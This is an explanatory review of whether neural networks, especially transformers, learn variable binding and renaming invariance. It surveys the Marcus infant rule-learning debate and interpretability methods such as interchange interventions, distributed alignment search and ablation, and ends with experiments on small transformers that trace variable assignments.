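# Variable Binding and Renaming Invariance in Neural Networks

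## What are variable binding and renaming?

A variable is a placeholder, like the x in an equation, that can stand for different things on different occasions. Binding a variable means linking it to a value so that a later step can find the value through the placeholder. Algebra, formal logic and programming languages all depend on this operation, and many linguists and psychologists think human reasoning does too. Standard neural networks have no such operation built in. They consist of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Cognitive scientists have disagreed since at least 1988 about whether a network can learn to bind variables anyway, and whether it then treats their names as arbitrary labels. That year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks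 could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

### The parts of a language model

Much of the recent work concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict the next token in a text. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a single letter or digit. Networks compute with numbers, so the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that it looks up in a table with one row per token. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them. The table marks x and y as the same kind of thing only if training happens to give them similar rows.

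Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer in turn reads it and adds something to it. By the final layer, the vector at the last position has to contain enough information to predict the next token.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how relevant every earlier position is, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. A head uses the same learned parameters for all tokens, which matters for the argument below.

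### Binding and dereferencing

Take a program of three lines:

```
a = 3
b = a
query b
```

The answer is 3. The variables are a and b, and 3 is a value. The first line binds a to 3, and the second binds b to whatever a holds. Dereferencing b means retrieving its value, which takes two steps, from b to a and then from a to 3. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) calls the number of steps the referential depth, so b has depth two and a has depth one.

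A conventional computer does this with memory addresses. The variable picks out a location, the location holds the value, and the same copying instruction works for any value. A transformer could do something similar, as Wu and colleagues point out, because its attention heads can read from and write to particular portions of the residual stream. But training need not produce a network that uses them this way. A network that always answered with the first number in the program would also get these three lines right, without binding anything.

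A role is a place in a structure, whatever item fills it. In the program, the variable a fills the roles "left-hand side of line one" and "right-hand side of line two". In the syllable sequence "ga ti ga", ga fills the role of the repeated item and ti that of the middle one. Roles need binding to their fillers just as variables need binding to their values. One early scheme for doing this with vectors, the tensor product, multiplies a vector for the role by a vector for the filler.

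### Consistent renaming

If a and b are only names, replacing them with other names should make no difference. The program p = 3, q = p, query q has the same answer as the original. The standard example comes from the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which λx.x+1 is the function that takes a number x and returns x+1. The expression λy.y+1 is the same function. Logicians call changing one into the other alpha-renaming, and the two expressions alpha-equivalent.

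Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, make this exact. They divide the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, such as variable names, and tokens with a fixed meaning, such as digits and the plus sign. A consistent renaming is then a bijection f on the vocabulary, a one-to-one exchange of tokens, which shuffles the interchangeable tokens among themselves and leaves the others alone. Applying f to a sequence x means applying it to every token in turn. Write M(x) for the model's output on x. The model has renaming invariance if, for every such f and every input,

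$$M(f(x)) = f(M(x)).$$

In words: rename the input, and the output is the original output with the same renaming applied.

The renaming must be one-to-one. If both a and b became c, the program would read c = 3, c = c, query c, and would lose its structure. Someone must also choose in advance which tokens are interchangeable, since replacing 3 with 7, for example, should change the program's answer.

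Strictly speaking, the property is equivariance, M(f(x)) = f(M(x)), though Işık and Li call it invariance. Invariance in the mathematical sense would be M(f(x)) = M(x), meaning that renaming the input leaves the output unchanged. The two equations agree when a model has to apply λx.x+1 to 4, because the answer should be 5 whether the variable is x or y, and f doesn't change digits. They differ when the model has to write the function that applies λx.x+1 twice. The correct output is λx.x+2, and it should become λy.y+2 when x is renamed to y in the input.

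An ordinary transformer does not guarantee renaming invariance. Işık and Li describe the difficulty as a tension within the embedding table. The rows for x and y must differ for the network to tell the two variables apart, but once they differ, the network can learn behavior for one that it does not learn for the other. A token outside the training vocabulary has no row.

### Three tests of increasing strictness

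A small example distinguishes three degrees of invariance to renaming. Suppose a network learns to predict each next syllable in sequences of the form ABA, where A is always one of ga, li, ni and ta, and B is always one of ti, na, gi and la. Training includes "ga ti ga" and "li na li" but leaves out "ga na ga". After training, the network receives two syllables and must predict the third.

| Test | Prompt and right answer | What is new |
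|---|---|---|
| New combination | ga na → ga | Each syllable has stood in this position before, but never with the other |
| Role reversal | ti ga → ti | Both syllables are familiar, but ti has only ever been the middle one and ga only an outer one |
| Unseen token | wo fe → wo | Neither syllable occurred in training |

A network can pass the new-combination test using four separate rules: a sequence that starts with ga ends with ga, one that starts with li ends with li, and likewise for ni and ta. It can ignore the middle syllable. These rules form a lookup table with no entry for a sequence that starts with ti, so the network fails on role reversal.

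To pass the role-reversal test, a network needs a mechanism that works for a syllable in a position where it never appeared. An attention head that copies whatever is in the first position would be enough. But even a perfect copying head may fail on "wo fe", because the vector it copies comes from an embedding that training never updated, and the network must then turn that vector back into a token. Since "wo" was never the right answer during training, every adjustment to its output weights made the network less likely to produce it.

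All three test items are renamings of "ga ti ga". Exchanging ti with na gives the first, exchanging ga with ti gives the second, and exchanging ga with wo and ti with fe gives the third. A network that satisfied the equation for every f and got "ga ti" right would therefore pass all three. A real network may satisfy the equation for exchanges within a role but violate it for exchanges across roles, so we can't infer from a good score on one test how it will do on another.

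Published tests do not always distinguish these. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates systematic thought with the pair "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". This pair counts as a role reversal only if the training text never had dogs being chased, and no language model trained on ordinary English meets that condition.

### Why networks were expected to fail

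In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Marcus (1998) shaped the debate by arguing against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks can explain the mind without symbols or variables.

Marcus describes each input as a list of features, each with a value, such as "the rightmost digit is 1". The training space consists of all inputs whose feature values each occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination did not. Whether an input is inside this space therefore depends on how the network encodes it. Every new word is outside if each word has its own unit, but a new word made of familiar sounds is inside if the units stand for phonetic features.

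His claim is that the networks then in use cannot carry a rule such as "the output equals the input" beyond the training space, and the reason lies in how backpropagation, the standard training procedure, changes a weight. For the connection from a unit a to an output unit j, the change is

$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta\,(t_j - o_j)\,o_j(1-o_j)\,h_a,$$

where η is the learning rate, t_j the target for unit j, o_j its actual activation and h_a the activation of unit a. If an input unit is off throughout training, h_a is always zero and its outgoing weights never move. Nor does the formula contain anything about the other output units. Whatever the weights into the "rose" unit learn about "a rose is a rose", the weights into the "blicket" unit do not learn it. Marcus compares an untrained unit to one that somebody has added to the network after training ended.

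Marcus backed this up with simulations. One network had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units, and had to reproduce a string of ten binary digits. He trained it only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0. Given ten 1s, it answered with nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or the number of layers did not help. Marcus acknowledges that the network's answer was a reasonable induction, since the last digit of the output was never 1 in training, but the people he asked informally had generalized differently.

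In another simulation, Marcus used a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its previous internal state back in. The network learned sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it sometimes produced "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes no particular word, but not "blicket". Marcus argues that a network trained on 999 words this way would still fail to complete the sentence for the thousandth.

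Marcus also tested a network that had prior experience with every unit, because people know a word from other contexts before they meet it in a new pattern. He first trained the ten-digit network to copy all strings, including odd numbers, and then to reverse strings using only even numbers. It failed to reverse the odd ones. This is close to the role-reversal case, in which a familiar item appears in a role where the network has not seen it, and it suggests that familiarity with a token is not enough for the network to apply a new pattern to it.

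Networks can also reach the right answer in a way that fails after further training. Marcus trained a recurrent network on sentences in which John and Bill love Mary and Susan, then gave it "John blickets". It predicted Mary and Susan about equally, as a person might, with activations of about 0.70. But after further training on "John blickets Susan", it predicted Mary less strongly. The network had treated the two names alike because their training had been alike, and nothing else linked them once their training differed.

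Marcus's argument applies only partly to transformers. He limited his conclusion to models that train each connection independently, and he sketched a network that could handle variables. It has a separate bank of units for each variable and an operation that copies the contents of one bank to another, though he would count it as an implementation of symbols, not an alternative to them. An attention head looks rather like that copying operation. It uses the same weights for all tokens, so what it learns by copying ga can apply to ti, and the argument doesn't apply to the middle of the network. The argument still applies almost unchanged at the two ends, because the embedding table and the output weights have a separate row for each token.

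Having the right parts also doesn't ensure that a network will learn to use them. Griffiths and colleagues think modern networks have largely undercut the old case for symbols in the mind, but they still report that new architectures alone were not enough to settle the debate, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data often failed to generalise systematically.

### The infant experiment and its aftermath

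In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tried to show that infants do what these networks could not. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern. Half heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga", and the others heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". They then had twelve test trials made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In each trial, a sentence played for as long as the infant kept looking at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker, and the researchers measured the looking time. This is an unseen-token test, at least relative to the experiment's own training.

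In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at sentences that broke the pattern they had heard, averaging 9.0 seconds against 6.3 for consistent sentences. Alhama and Zuidema (2019) explain in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* that the infants might have picked up on a regular alternation between voiced and unvoiced consonants instead. A second experiment removed this cue, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sentences. A third compared AAB with ABB, so that infants could not distinguish the patterns by the mere presence of a doubled syllable, and all 16 looked longer at the inconsistent sentences. The team concluded that infants extract rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third", and reported that a simple recurrent network trained on the same sentences could not tell the patterns apart.

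Two recent studies cast doubt on the infant result. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the second experiment with the original recordings on 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for almost the same time at consistent sentences (6.52 seconds) and inconsistent ones (6.60 seconds). The team acknowledges that the English-sounding syllables may have been too strange for Dutch infants. But *ManyBabies 3* (2025), which tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, also found no significant effect, and its Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no effect. An earlier meta-analysis of more than 60 studies found an overall effect, though Geambașu and colleagues note that it also found signs that failed studies had gone unpublished.

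This removes the best evidence that people can extend patterns to new words as early as seven months and after so little exposure. The criticism of the networks still applies, because older children and adults clearly can do this, and the argument about training spaces never depended on infants.

The psychologists Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman, who invented the simple recurrent network, responded with a simulation. Infants have had months of listening before they are tested, so Seidenberg and Elman gave their network some experience too. Vilcu and Hadley's *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks* reports that they first trained the network on a long stream drawn from 120 syllables to indicate whether each syllable matched the one before. They then used eight of those syllables to train it to output 0 after ABA sentences and 1 after ABB sentences. On four test sentences with other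 syllables, it produced 0.004 and 0.008 for the ABA pair, and 0.853 and 0.622 for the ABB pair.

Marcus objected that the rule was still there, only hidden. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, replied that feedback does not turn a network into a rule-follower: "the bit is not a variable and the network is not a rule." Marcus answered that the rule was in the external teacher, which had to check, for any syllables x and y, whether x equals y. Alhama and Zuidema agree with Seidenberg and Elman that a training signal which follows a rule does not put that rule into the network. But they also observe that no one gave the infants feedback or labelled examples of both patterns, and that it is unclear where a baby would get a signal for sameness.

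A more damaging question is whether the simulation worked. Vilcu and Hadley rebuilt it as closely as they could and ran it from 64 different sets of random starting weights. They counted a network as successful if all four outputs came within 0.3 of their targets, a standard that the published 0.622 would have missed. Fifteen of the 64 networks (23 per cent) succeeded. Random outputs would succeed only 0.81 per cent of the time, so the networks had learned something, but most had not learned the pattern. When Vilcu and Hadley encoded the syllables so that no two shared any active features, 8 of 128 networks passed the four-sentence test and none passed a test with 30 new sentences. With slightly longer patterns, ABCA against ABCB, all 64 networks failed.

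The test syllables in all these runs had also appeared in the first phase of training, so even the successes involved familiar tokens in a new task.

Another reply raised a methodological problem that has outlasted the models. Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin examined the internal states of a recurrent network that had learned to divide speech into words, recording them after each test sentence. A statistical procedure could separate the states for consistent sentences from those for inconsistent ones, which they took as a sign that the network had picked up the pattern. As Alhama and Zuidema relate, Marcus pointed out that with only four distinct test sentences and 80 hidden units, some way of separating the states was almost bound to exist. He also argued that even a real difference in the states would mean little unless it had a causal effect on what the network did.

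## How can one test whether a network computes with variables?

In his reply to Christiansen and Curtin, Marcus essentially asked for a causal test. If part of a network holds a variable, changing that part should change the output in the way that changing the variable would. Researchers can now run such a test in several ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) calls one of them, the interchange intervention, the standard tool for studying how language models bind things together. This intervention takes more work than checking a network's answers or looking for a variable in its internal states, but those easier methods can mislead.

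### Why correct answers and probes are not enough

A network can answer correctly without computing with variables. At one stage of training, the accuracy of the network that Wu and colleagues studied had risen from about 12 per cent to 56 per cent, mostly because it tended to output the number on the first or second line of the program. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the answer was on the first line, so testing it only on such programs would have made it seem able to dereference variables.

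Better test inputs help, but even perfect accuracy can be consistent with several algorithms. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. AABB and ABCD are therefore true, and ABCC is false. One algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another stores the first object and computes everything else in the last step. Both always give the correct answer, so input-output testing cannot distinguish them.

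One way to look inside is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input, such as the value of the variable a, from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + c),$$

where h is an internal vector, W and c are weights learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, h contains information about the property. But the probe is a separate model, and as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out, its success leaves open whether the original network uses that information.

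A probe can read a variable's value from a network's internal state even when the network doesn't use that value. Suppose a program sets a = 3 and b = 7 and then queries a. The network's last internal vector is (3, 7) and its output weights are (1, 0), so it outputs 3 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 3. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers the value of b perfectly, but changing the 7 to any other number would not change the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument with a different small network.

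Trained networks also carry information they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks trained on artificial strings encoded some properties incidentally. Making their internal vectors smaller lowered the probe's accuracy but not the networks' accuracy on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions that networks can also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split internal vectors into many features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output much more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe.

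A probe can also miss information that the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the image patches showing the objects, but replacing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all 26 variables after each line of a program, and even at the best layer the probes got the complete list right only 8.90 per cent of the time. Interventions on the same network could still steer its answers, which suggests that it tracks only the bindings it needs and doesn't keep the whole list in one place.

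### Causal abstraction, step by step

The alternative is to write down the algorithm that the network might be running, interfere with both in the same way, and see whether they respond alike. If they always do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: it leaves out most of the detail but gets the causes and effects right. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues divides the method into three stages, which are to formulate a hypothesis, match its variables to parts of the network, and test the match by intervening. A short program can serve as an example:

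```
a = 3
b = 7
c = a
query c
```

The hypothesis is an algorithm with one intermediate variable, P:

1. Find the variable on the right-hand side of c's line and call it P.
2. Return the number that P holds.

Here P is a, so the algorithm returns 3.

The researcher then has to guess where the network keeps P. Say the guess is the residual stream at the last position, after the fourth layer. Nobody knows in advance which vector would mean "P is b" at that point, so nobody can simply write it in. But the network will produce the vector itself if it runs on a program in which P is b:

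```
a = 5
b = 2
c = b
query c
```

The first program is the base input and this one is the source input. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher runs the network on the source and saves the vector at the chosen place. She then runs the network on the base, replaces the vector at the same place with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run.

Making the same swap in the algorithm sets P to b and leaves everything else in the base program alone, so the algorithm now returns 7. Neither program normally gives that answer, and the source program doesn't even contain a 7. If the network answers 7, it must have combined "look up b" from one program with "b = 7" from the other. The numbers in the two programs all differ, so other answers are informative too:

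| Network's answer after the swap | What the swapped vector probably carried |
|---|---|
| 7 | Which variable to look up |
| 2 | The source program's answer, already retrieved |
| 5 | The first number in the source program, as a shortcut would need |
| 3 | Nothing that affects the answer here |

The 2021 paper uses addition as its example. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and then adds the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) normally gives 6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) normally gives 15. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

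In symbols, let N be the network, A the algorithm, L the chosen part of the network, x the base input and x′ the source input. The test is whether

$$N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = A_{P \leftarrow x'}(x).$$

The left side is the network's output on x when L has the contents it had on x′. The right side is the algorithm's output on x when P has the value it had on x′. For the algorithm to be a causal abstraction, the equation must hold for every pair of inputs. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the equation must hold for each of them and for swaps of several at once.

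*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own part of the network, ignores the rest, and translates the contents of each part into values of its variable. The vector at L on a given input stands for the value P has on that input. If two inputs produce the same vector at L but different values of P, the translation fails and the alignment is wrong.

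A wrong alignment doesn't refute the algorithm, since the network may keep P in a different layer or at a different position. Researchers therefore repeat the test in many places.

### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely pass the test on every pair of inputs, so researchers usually report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. They usually measure it on a sample, because the number of possible swaps grows quickly. Hierarchical equality with only three shapes has 81 possible inputs, and swapping both of its intermediate variables at once, each from its own source, allows 81³ = 531,441 combinations.

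Suppose we draw 100 pairs of four-line programs like the ones above, and the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's in 88 of them, an accuracy of 0.88. This score is inflated by pairs in which the swap should change nothing. If c is equally likely to refer to a or b, P will have the same value in the base and the source in about half the pairs. Suppose this happens in exactly 50. In those pairs, even a vector with no influence on the answer would pass, provided the network normally answers correctly, so such a vector would score about 0.50 overall. If the network matched the algorithm in all 50 of those pairs, it matched in only 38 of the other 50, so its accuracy where the swap should make a difference is 0.76.

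In the extreme case, where each source input is identical to its base input, interchange-intervention accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy, as the theory paper notes. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the input pairs.

A network can also have perfect ordinary accuracy but an imperfect score under intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that decides whether two statements are both true and gets all four possible inputs right. The algorithm it is compared with has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of them, giving a score of 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

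### Distributed alignment search

So far the swap has replaced a whole vector. But one vector may hold several variables, and a variable need not have units of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can make a correct hypothesis look false. Their example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that has to say whether both are 1. The hypothesised algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks whether both are 1. The network has two hidden units,

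$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and says yes if their sum exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs yes. In the network, swapping the first hidden unit changes h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs no. But the hidden vector is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden vectors back, swap the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward again, the network outputs yes, and it matches the algorithm on all the other pairs too. So the network does implement the hypothesized algorithm, and the first swap failed because it assumed that each unit held one variable.

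Distributed alignment search looks for the right directions automatically. It replaces only the component of the base vector that lies along certain directions:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The rows of the matrix R are orthonormal directions, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying a vector by R gives its coordinates along these directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns coordinates back into a vector. *ReFT* (2024) writes the operation in essentially this form and adapts it to fine-tune language models.

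An example with two dimensions and one direction is enough to show how it works. Let h_base = (2, 1), h_source = (0, 5) and R = (0.6, 0.8). R has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

- The base's coordinate along R is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- The source's coordinate along R is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.
- The difference is 2, so the base has to move two steps along R, which is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
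- The new vector is (2, 1) + (1.2, 1.6) = (3.2, 2.6).

As a check, the coordinate of (3.2, 2.6) along R is 1.92 + 2.08 = 4, the same as the source's. Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1, the same as the base's. If P lies along R, this swap changes P and leaves any information in the perpendicular direction unchanged. Swapping individual units can't do that. Swapping the first unit gives (0, 1) and swapping the second gives (2, 5), and each swap changes the coordinates along both directions.

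In practice, gradient descent finds R while the network's weights stay frozen. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer the network should give after the swap, and training adjusts R to make that answer more probable. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the position and the number of directions.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. For the algorithm that first works out whether each pair matches, they found directions in the first layer with an interchange-intervention accuracy of up to 1.00, where guessing would give about 0.50. Matching variables to whole units gave at most 0.73. For the algorithm that remembers the first object, the best score was 0.55. The intervention therefore clearly favours the first algorithm, which testing answers alone could not have shown. The scores are probably a little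 too high, because they are the best of three runs and come from the same pairs used to learn R.

A search this flexible might also raise the score of a network that has learned nothing. To check, the team ran it on networks with random weights. The search could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the 16-number input.

Even a perfect score doesn't show how abstract a variable is. The same team studied a language model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The team found directions that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second search inside those directions recovered the identity of one of the words almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98). The apparent variable for the relation was a record of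 the two words. In the hierarchical equality network, the same check found no trace of the first object in the variable for whether the first pair matched.

### Telling the token from the role

What an intervention can show depends on how the base and source inputs differ. Wu and colleagues changed only the number at the end of the chain of variables and counted a swap as successful if the network then gave the new number. This traces the number's path through the network, but it can't show whether a vector that carries the number also carries the role the number fills.

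Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built one pair of prompts to detect roles and another to detect tokens. Each prompt gives two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and an incomplete third. They used random English tokens, but the syllables from the infant experiment will do here:

| Pair | Base | Source | Answer after the swap if the part carries the role | Answer if it carries the token |
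|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different roles | ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe | ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo | fe | wo |
| Different tokens | ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe | ga ti ga, li na li, fe wo | wo | fe |

In both prompts in the first row, the first example ends in ga, the second ends in li, and the right answer is wo. But in the base the last syllable of each example repeats the first, while in the source it repeats the second. Suppose we copy an attention head's output at those last syllables from the source into the base. If the output encodes only "ga" and "li", the answer should stay wo. If it encodes "the item that repeats the second", the network should treat the base as an ABB problem and answer fe.

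In the second row, both prompts follow ABA and differ only in the order of the last two syllables. A head at the final position that carries the role "same as the first item" has the same output in both prompts, so swapping its output leaves the answer at wo. A head that has already retrieved the token carries fe in the source, so swapping its output should change the answer to fe. The answer also stays at wo if a head does nothing, so only a shift towards fe is evidence in this row, and both pairs of prompts are needed to identify both kinds of head.

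The short program above has a similar gap. Its variable b is on the second line in both versions, so an answer of 7 might mean that the vector carried the name b, or that it carried "second line". Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed inputs to distinguish such hypotheses. In one example, the base lists what four people love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea), and the question is about Tim. The source lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is about Ann. If the swapped vector carries Ann's position in the source, which is second, the answer in the base should be jam. If it carries the name Ann, the answer should be ale. If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be pie. However, a network that had already worked out the source's answer would also output pie, so the team needed a further experiment to rule that out.

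### Scoring single heads

Swapping one attention head out of hundreds may shift the probabilities the network assigns to possible answers without changing the answer it gives, so counting changed answers would miss the effect. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, can measure it. The method divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied the method to components of language models, gives the example of a drug that affects patients both directly and by changing whether they take aspirin. In a network, the cause is a change to the prompt, and the intermediate step can be a single attention head.

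Yang and colleagues use a score based on logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Let y be the correct answer to the base prompt and y* the answer expected after the swap. Write f(y) for the logit of y on the base prompt, and f*(y) for its logit after the swap. The head's score is

$$s = \bigl(f^{*}(y^{*}) - f^{*}(y)\bigr) - \bigl(f(y^{*}) - f(y)\bigr).$$

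Suppose the model normally gives wo a logit of 12 and fe a logit of 7, so fe is behind by 5. After we swap one head, wo has 10 and fe has 9, so fe is behind by 1. The score is −1 − (−5) = 4. The model still answers wo, but swapping this head has closed most of the gap. Yang and colleagues ranked the heads by their average score over 20 randomly chosen prompts that the model had answered correctly.

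A high score doesn't show which later component uses the head's output. Path patching can help by testing a particular connection. It changes what one component passes to another while holding other routes at their base values.

### Sufficiency and necessity

When a swap changes the answer as predicted, the swapped part is sufficient to control the answer, at least on those inputs, but it may not be necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often conclude that a part is the mechanism because it controls the behaviour, even though other parts might control it equally well and the network might produce the same behaviour without it.

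Ablation tests whether a part is necessary by removing it and checking whether performance suffers. Removing a part can mean setting its output to zero, replacing that output with its average over many inputs, adding random noise to it, or substituting the part's output on an unrelated input. Yang and colleagues removed the heads with the highest mediation scores one after another and measured the probability of the correct answer on 20 new prompts. Any network will break if it loses enough heads, so they ran a comparison in which they replaced each high-scoring head on the removal list with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer. The correct answer became improbable far sooner when they removed the high-scoring heads.

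Patching can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on its direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that detects the phrase "Nobel Peace", using information about "Nobel" from an attention head and about "Peace" from the embedding. To test sufficiency, we run the network on a different phrase and patch in activations from the "Nobel Peace" run. Only patching the neuron restores the original behaviour, because the head and the embedding each supply half of what it needs. To test necessity, we run the network on "Nobel Peace" and patch in activations from the other run. Patching any one of the neuron, the head or the embedding then breaks the behaviour, so all three are necessary. The sufficiency test alone would have missed the head and the embedding.

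Ablation tells us less about what a part of the network carries. Geiger and colleagues note in their theory paper that it can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. In the four-line program, deleting the vector at the chosen place could make the answer wrong whether that vector held the name of the variable to look up, the number already retrieved, or the first number in the program. The interchange intervention distinguishes these cases because each would produce a different digit.

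## What do small transformers learn from tasks with variables?

Researchers who train a small network from scratch know all of its training data, which is rarely true of a large language model. Wu and colleagues trained one to dereference variables in short programs. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained another on algebra problems whose letters change meaning from one problem to the next. Both networks learned mechanisms that work for any letter that appeared in training, but also kept cruder strategies.

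### Following a chain of assignments

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs. Each has sixteen lines that assign a digit or another variable to one of the 26 lowercase letters, and a seventeenth line that queries a letter. This is a shortened example:

```
t = 9
u = t
k = 4
r = k
m = r
query m
```

The network has to trace m back to 4 in three steps and ignore the other chain, which ends in 9. The real programs need one to four such steps, in equal proportions. In early experiments with simpler programs, networks could use shortcuts, such as picking the number at the end of the longest chain. The team therefore made the generator more likely to extend chains that were already long, so that a program usually contains several long chains.

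The transformer had 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and 37.8 million parameters. In the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the network learned to answer with the digit on line 1 or sometimes line 2. This often works because line 1 always contains a digit, as there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains tend to start there. A second jump began around step 14,000 and took accuracy to 99 per cent. By the end of training, at step 105,400, the network was right on more than 99.9 per cent of programs it had not seen. Five more runs with different random starting weights went through the same three phases.

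To find out how the trained network does this, the team changed the digit at the root of the chain and used interchange interventions to trace where the new digit went. In the example, 4 starts at its position on the line k = 4. Head 5 of layer 6, with a smaller contribution from a head in layer 7, copies it to the right-hand side of r = k. Heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 carry it to the right-hand side of m = r and beyond, and three heads in layer 11 move it to the position where the network outputs its answer. One head in layer 8 works on both the second and third steps, so the network doesn't have a separate head for each step. The tracing worked less well on chains of four assignments, where the signal disappeared after the second.

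The network also solved chains of up to 13 assignments, as long as the answer was not on line 1 or 2. A digit that moves one line per layer can't get through 13 assignments and reach the answer in 12 layers, so the network may also pass variable names along the chain and skip some steps. An intervention that changes only the digit would not reveal this. Alternatively, the test may be easier than it sounds, because if these programs still had sixteen assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines and so very few wrong digits to choose from.

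### Names and numbers in separate places

At the right-hand side of k = 4, the residual stream has to hold both the value, 4, and the variable name, k. Wu and colleagues looked for both at the input to layer 6. They reduced the 512-number vectors to the 256 directions with the most variation, then trained one classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the letter, with a penalty that made each use as few directions as possible. The digit classifier kept 10 directions and the letter classifier kept 26.

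They then swapped only those directions between two programs. Swapping the ten directions changed the answer as predicted in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping the 26 did so in 87.08 per cent. The network therefore stores a variable's name separately from its value and can use either without the other, much as a computer separates an address from the data stored there.

The number of directions suggests that the network may have one for each of the ten digits and 26 letters. Such a network could treat all 26 letters alike and still have no direction for a 27th. Nobody knows what this network would do with a new name, because all 26 letters occurred in training. In one run, Wu and colleagues held out a tenth of the letter-digit pairs, and accuracy was about as high as before. The network therefore passed a new-combination test, but the team did not try an unseen-token test.

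*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) comes closer to a role-reversal test. Its two-layer transformer reads assignments such as b = 17 and works out a sum such as b + 19. The task uses 12 variables and addition modulo 59, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 58. During training, certain variables never appeared in certain positions in the sum. The trained network got 99.6 per cent of sums right when those variables appeared in those positions.

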